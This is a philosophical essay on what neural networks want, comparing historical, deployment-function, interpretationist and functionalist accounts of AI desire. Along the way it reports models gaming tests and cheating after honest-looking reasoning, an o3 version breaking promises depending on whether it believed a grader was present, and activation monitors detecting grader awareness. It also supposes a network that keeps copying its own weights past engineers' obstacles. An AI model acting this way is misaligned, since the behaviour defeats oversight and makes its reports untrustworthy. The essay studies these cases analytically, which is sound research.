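The reasoning that preceded the answers probably explains this. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent included an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one was wrong. The encouraging prompt had made such reasoning likely. When the prompt was removed, the model had to become more inclined to reason this way by default for the same text to be probable. The effect appeared in all the other OpenAI models trained on the same answers, but it was weaker, so some of it may depend on a hidden similarity between GPT-4o-mini and its own writing.

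### Whether researchers can check which states earned the credit

A defender of the historical view can reply that these cases are a problem only if one looks at the outputs. Papineau's schema is about states inside a network, and an update can strengthen states that had nothing to do with the output's merits. In the experiment with honest answers, training rewarded honesty but strengthened thoughts about passing the tests. In the experiment with Spanish, the instruction led training to strengthen an existing mechanism for following requests. On this view, the relevant history is the record of which states were active and strengthened, and we have no reason to expect models with different records to behave alike.

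This reply is good in principle, but it could easily end up explaining nothing. After any surprising result, one can suppose that training must have credited some state that would explain it. A complete history has a different problem. The starting weights and a full list of updates determine the final weights exactly, so predicting behaviour from them amounts to studying the network itself. A useful history has to be short enough to understand and available before the test.

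Turner counts the experiment with honest answers as a success for his view, because that view led him to suggest that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour. He admits he didn't predict the exact result. Another commenter objected that many people would have guessed the outcome if they had known the design, although thinking of the experiment was the harder part.

One of the researchers made a more exact prediction in the discussion. If choosing training answers whose reasoning didn't mention the tests cut the number of mentions in half, they expected the effect to shrink by 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent in the other models. This is a fair test of the claim that training reinforced thoughts about the tests, because anyone could count the mentions before training began.

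Written reasoning is an unreliable record, however, because some models reasoned honestly and then cheated. Højmark and colleagues cite a more direct method, which Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. This is close to the history required for the reply, but only half of it. To know whether training credited this awareness, researchers would also have to find out whether it changed what the model did in those episodes and whether the change raised the score.

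Another option is to test a model's motives at intervals during training, as Højmark and colleagues recommend, rather than infer them from its training history. Their method requires testers to guess whom the model might be trying to please, and it can miss an aim that nobody has thought of. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that their model was misaligned. After cybersecurity incidents involving its released models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a security exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets.

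## Accounts that fix content by present use instead of history

Testing a model's motives directly, as Højmark and colleagues did, doesn't require knowing how the model acquired them. Some theories of content also leave out history. On these theories, what a network wants depends on what people use it for, on which desires best explain its behaviour, or on what its internal states do now. If any of these theories is right, the first premise of the argument that networks desire what training rewarded is false, because past selection doesn't determine what a desire is for.

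### Deployment functions

Training may have rewarded a chatbot mostly for predicting text, though people use it to answer questions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that the use determines what the chatbot's parts are for. The programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference, ESPP (2026), gives the author as Iwan Williams, who also devised the example of Poland's new capital. He defines two kinds of "deployment function":

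- An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

In the Roman concrete example, the Romans' intentions determined what the concrete as a whole was for, and chemistry determined how its minerals helped, so nobody had to know about the plates for them to have a function. Similarly, if people use the summariser to find out what matters in a report, and one of its circuits helps by picking out the main finding, then that is the circuit's function, even if no engineer has ever noticed the circuit.

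One of Williams's three requirements for a theory of functions in AI systems is normativity, which means that a part can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Robert Cummins's weaker notion of function, from 1975, does not meet this requirement. It defines a part's function as roughly whatever the part contributes to some capacity of the whole that somebody wants to explain. If the circuit stops picking out main findings, then on Cummins's account its role has changed, but on Williams's account it has malfunctioned, because people still rely on the system to summarise.

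The theory must also allow for misrepresentation. If a state's deployment function is to carry information about the main finding, but it responds to a remark about drainage, it misrepresents that remark as the main finding. Historical theories also meet both requirements, so Williams's case against them depends on the remaining one, explanatory relevance. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build more useful models. Williams argues that they are therefore interested in how a component helps with the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from what it did in training.

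His account also avoids the Swampman problem. If the company found a chance duplicate of the summariser and put it to work, the duplicate's parts would have functions straight away.

A defender of the historical view can reply that explanatory relevance sometimes favours history. Some of the failures that researchers most want to predict come from states that are useful to no one after training. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested used its beliefs about a grader to decide whether to break a promise. If the state behind those beliefs only does harm in deployment, it contributes nothing to the model's deployment function. It then has no deployment function of its own, and the account gives researchers no reason to say that it represents a grader. They could say that it has a Cummins function, since it contributes to the model's capacity to get high scores, but they couldn't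 then say that it was in error when there was no grader. A historical theory lets them say both, which seems an advantage in the study of misbehaviour.

### Whether deployment functions could be desires

Williams is concerned with what internal states represent and doesn't offer a theory of desire. The simplest way to extend his account to desire would be to say that a system wants whatever people design, deploy or use it for. Its designers' intentions would then determine what it wanted, however it behaved. People's purposes can also conflict. A company might deploy a chatbot to sell insurance, while a customer uses it to find out whether they need any. The chatbot would then want both to sell the customer a policy and to give them impartial advice, even if only one of these purposes affected what it told them.

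A more careful extension would use the definition for components. If a state already plays the role of a desire, its content would be whichever of its effects contribute to the system's deployment function. People's intentions would determine which effects count, but would not themselves be the content. Suppose a state steers the summariser towards the kind of text that raters like, and this usually makes the summaries clearer. The network could then want text of that kind, even though its designers never wanted such text for its own sake.

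On this version, a network's aims can differ from its users' aims, and even oppose them if somebody else wants this. A swindler's chatbot, for example, has the function of taking its users' money. But the account can't describe a network whose aims oppose those of everyone who designs, deploys or uses it. Suppose a network keeps trying to copy its own weights to another computer, and finds a way round each obstacle that engineers create. Nobody wants the copies, and making them doesn't help with anything that anybody does want. The state behind this behaviour has no deployment function, so the network doesn't count as wanting to copy itself. Papineau's schema can at least treat this desire, like a schemer's, as a new combination of older concepts. Williams could reasonably say that the content of desires comes from somewhere other than deployment, but his account would then not be a rival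 to the historical theory of what networks want.

### Interpretationism

An interpretationist could easily say what that network wants. On this view, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett made influential, a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that no particular neuron, or anything else inside the system, need correspond to a given desire, and that the system needn't be conscious or intelligent.

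Lederman and Mahowald come to the view through a puzzle about names. Some people think of a language model as a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this can explain why a model's new sentences are meaningful, because the words and their arrangement can inherit meaning from the training text. It is harder to explain in this way how a name the model invents can refer to something new, since nobody in the training text used the name for that thing. If the model has intentions, the explanation is simple, because it can intend the name to refer to the new thing. If interpretationism is true, the fact that intentions explain this behaviour well is evidence that the model has them.

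Interpretationists work out a system's beliefs and desires together. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the method, the desires are the goals that the system's actions promote, and the beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. *AI Wellbeing* applies this to an agent in Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model plans what each resident does. The agent met every other resident, invited them to a Valentine's Day party, asked what activities they would like and used their answers. The goal of holding a party explains these conversations well, since they would otherwise have little to do with one another. The goal was easy to find, though, because the researchers had written it into the agent's initial description.

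Interpretationism is strongest when a network does something we would not expect from its reward history. An interpretationist can say that the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the end of the level, and that description would also have predicted what the agent did on the next level.

The obvious objection to interpretationism is that a thermostat's behaviour also fits a desire for the room to be at 70 degrees. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett avoids this by requiring that beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A wiring diagram explains a thermostat well. Nobody can yet explain a large model from its weights, so a desire is often the best explanation available. It would be strange if the model stopped wanting things once researchers understood its weights, but an interpretationist can answer that the pattern in its behaviour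 would remain and still be worth describing.

### Whether models behave consistently enough

Desires explain a system's behavior only if the system pursues the same end by different means. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of this in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT-3 made higher offers if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but as the responder it asked for a smaller share if it had already played the proposer. Programming agents provide better evidence, because they divide a large job into smaller ones, run tests and revise plans that fail.

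Goldstein and Levinstein also give several reasons for caution about these agents. The user's prompt sets an agent's goals, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Neither reason seems very serious, since an employee can adopt her manager's goal and really have it, and someone with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea. The agents in Smallville also did keep a record of what had happened to them. A more serious worry, which they take from Raphaël Millière, is that human-feedback training and similar methods produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. An agent's apparent goal might then be a patchwork of tendencies from pretraining, later training and the instructions it has just received.

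The same worry applies to chatbots, since a small change of wording can alter their behaviour a lot. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so a model playing chess wants to win and has no interest in a poem it wrote in another conversation. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and that models often don't believe what they say.

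The suggestion that the model is trying to please the user would support the view that training on ratings makes a model want approval. But one can describe almost any answer after the fact as an attempt to please somebody. To test the suggestion, one must first specify what would please this user and then check whether the model does it under many different wordings. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the question as open and propose a similar test of whether a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt.

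A historical theorist might add that when interpretations of a network succeed, it is usually because of how the network was trained. That is true, but an interpretationist can accept it and use the training record as evidence about how the network will behave, just as a biographer uses a person's childhood. Training history could help us discover a network's desires without being part of what desires are.

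Error is a bigger problem for interpretationism. Suppose faulty hardware makes a maze-solving network turn left whatever it sees, so that it always ends up against the same wall. On a historical theory, some state in the network may still have the function of reaching the exit, just as Joe's damaged gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. An interpretationist has almost no behaviour from which to infer that aim. They could appeal to what the network would do if the hardware worked, but that relies on facts about what is still inside the network.

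### Present causal role

Some functionalists hold that to want something, a system must have an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on the rest of the system. On this view, a program that looked up each of its replies in an enormous table might behave exactly as Nora does and still want nothing. Only the system's present arrangement counts. Two networks with identical weights go through the same internal states given the same input, so they want the same things whatever their histories. DQN and a copy of its weights would have the same desires, and so would the summariser and its chance duplicate.

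Fixing content by present use fits the way researchers work. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the "toxic persona" feature and GPT-4o began giving malicious answers, they learned something about the feature's role without needing to know how it had formed. Williams similarly compared two kinds of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, according to the abstract in PhilPeople's list of his publications, *Iwan Williams*. He found that the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. Goldstein and Levinstein think this approach will settle questions about models' minds more easily than interpretationism will, because researchers have complete access to a network's internals. They add that they doubt a state is a belief or desire if it guides behaviour under one wording of a prompt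 but not another.

The claim about identical weights needs one qualification. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out that if meaning depends partly on a thing's surroundings, inspecting its inner workings may not be enough to settle what it means. Suppose one copy of an assistant is talking to Nora and another to Joe, and each is in a state that amounts to wanting to please "the user". The first copy wants to please Nora and the second wants to please Joe. This exception is fairly harmless because the difference comes from the copies' present surroundings, not their past.

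A defender of historical accounts can object that a state's role may show that it is a desire without showing what it is a desire for. Suppose a state leads the summariser to write informative summaries of short reports and padded summaries of long ones. The summariser may want all its summaries to be informative and fail with long reports, or it may want informative summaries of short reports and padded summaries of long ones, and always succeed. The state's present effects fit the second description perfectly, so present-use accounts face the disjunction problem again.

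The functionalist's best reply is to look at the rest of the network. If the summariser shortens a padded summary whenever it detects the padding, then it treats padding as a mistake, and the first description is better. If it never does anything like this, a functionalist has little reason to call the padding a mistake. A historical theorist can appeal to what earned the reward, though several effects may have earned it together. Papineau chooses among those effects by looking at how a creature's behaviour changes with its beliefs, which is also a fact about its present organisation, so his theory is closer to functionalism in practice than it first appears.

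### The summariser writes advertisements

Suppose the company stops using its summariser for reports and, without changing the weights, prompts it to write advertisements for a kettle maker. The kettle maker's marketing staff rate every draft, but nobody uses the ratings for training. When told that the staff love cheerful slogans but that plain descriptions sell more kettles, the network writes cheerful slogans. When told that the staff prefer plain descriptions but that slogans sell more, it writes plain descriptions. So it is still writing to please raters, not from a fixed habit of cheerfulness.

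| Account | What the network wants | A draft that pleases the staff but sells nothing | A chance duplicate doing the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment functions, in the simple extension to desire | To sell kettles | Frustrates its desire | Wants to sell kettles |
| Interpretationism | The staff's approval | Fulfils its desire | Wants the staff's approval |
| Present causal role | The staff's approval, if a suitable state guides its choice of words | Fulfils its desire | Wants whatever the original wants |
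| Historical theory | The staff's approval, if training favoured a suitable mechanism for winning approval | Fulfils its desire | Wants nothing |

On the deployment account, the network acquired a new desire on the day the company changed the prompt, although its weights had not changed. On the more careful extension, however, if writing to please the staff loses more sales than it wins, the mechanism responsible has no deployment function and isn't a desire for anything.

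On the other three accounts, the network wants approval as long as it contains a suitable state. If thousands of narrow rules produced the same drafts instead, an interpretationist could still say that the network wanted approval, but Papineau would deny it, as would a functionalist who requires an internal representation. Papineau also has to explain how the network can want the approval of marketing staff who took no part in its training. Training might have favoured a mechanism for pleasing whoever will judge the work, in which case the desire to please these particular people has a derived function.

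These disagreements barely affect prediction. Anyone who has seen the network respond to both prompts will expect the next draft to suit the staff. Someone who took "it wants to sell kettles" as a forecast would be wrong, but Williams's functions are meant to specify what a system is supposed to do rather than what it will do. The dispute about the chance duplicate doesn't affect prediction either. Supporters of all four accounts can still use a training record to help predict how the network will respond to untried prompts.

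The accounts differ over what counts as an error. When a slogan delights the staff but sells no kettles, only the deployment account counts this as an error. Both answers can be right, because they concern different failures. A sheepdog that rounds up the neighbours' children is bad at its job, but it may be getting what it wants. The company needs to know that its advertisements are failing, and deployment functions are well suited to describing that, but they are less useful for finding out what the network is aiming at instead.

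The historical and functionalist accounts can also differ on what counts as an error, though only in unusual cases. Suppose the company rounds off the network's weights to save memory, and this scrambles some of its connections. A state that used to track what the staff like now tracks what customers like, and the network begins to write advertisements that sell. On the historical account, the state is still for tracking the staff's tastes, so it now misrepresents them, and the advertisements sell because of that error. On the functionalist account, the state may represent the customers' tastes correctly, and the network may now want to please customers.

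Engineers could investigate by clearly telling the network again what the staff like. If it went back to pleasing them, both theories could agree that it had probably been mistaken about their tastes. If it kept pleasing customers whatever the engineers told it, a functionalist would conclude that its aim had changed, while a historical theorist could still say that it was malfunctioning. No further experiment on the network would settle that disagreement, because both sides would expect it to write the same advertisements.
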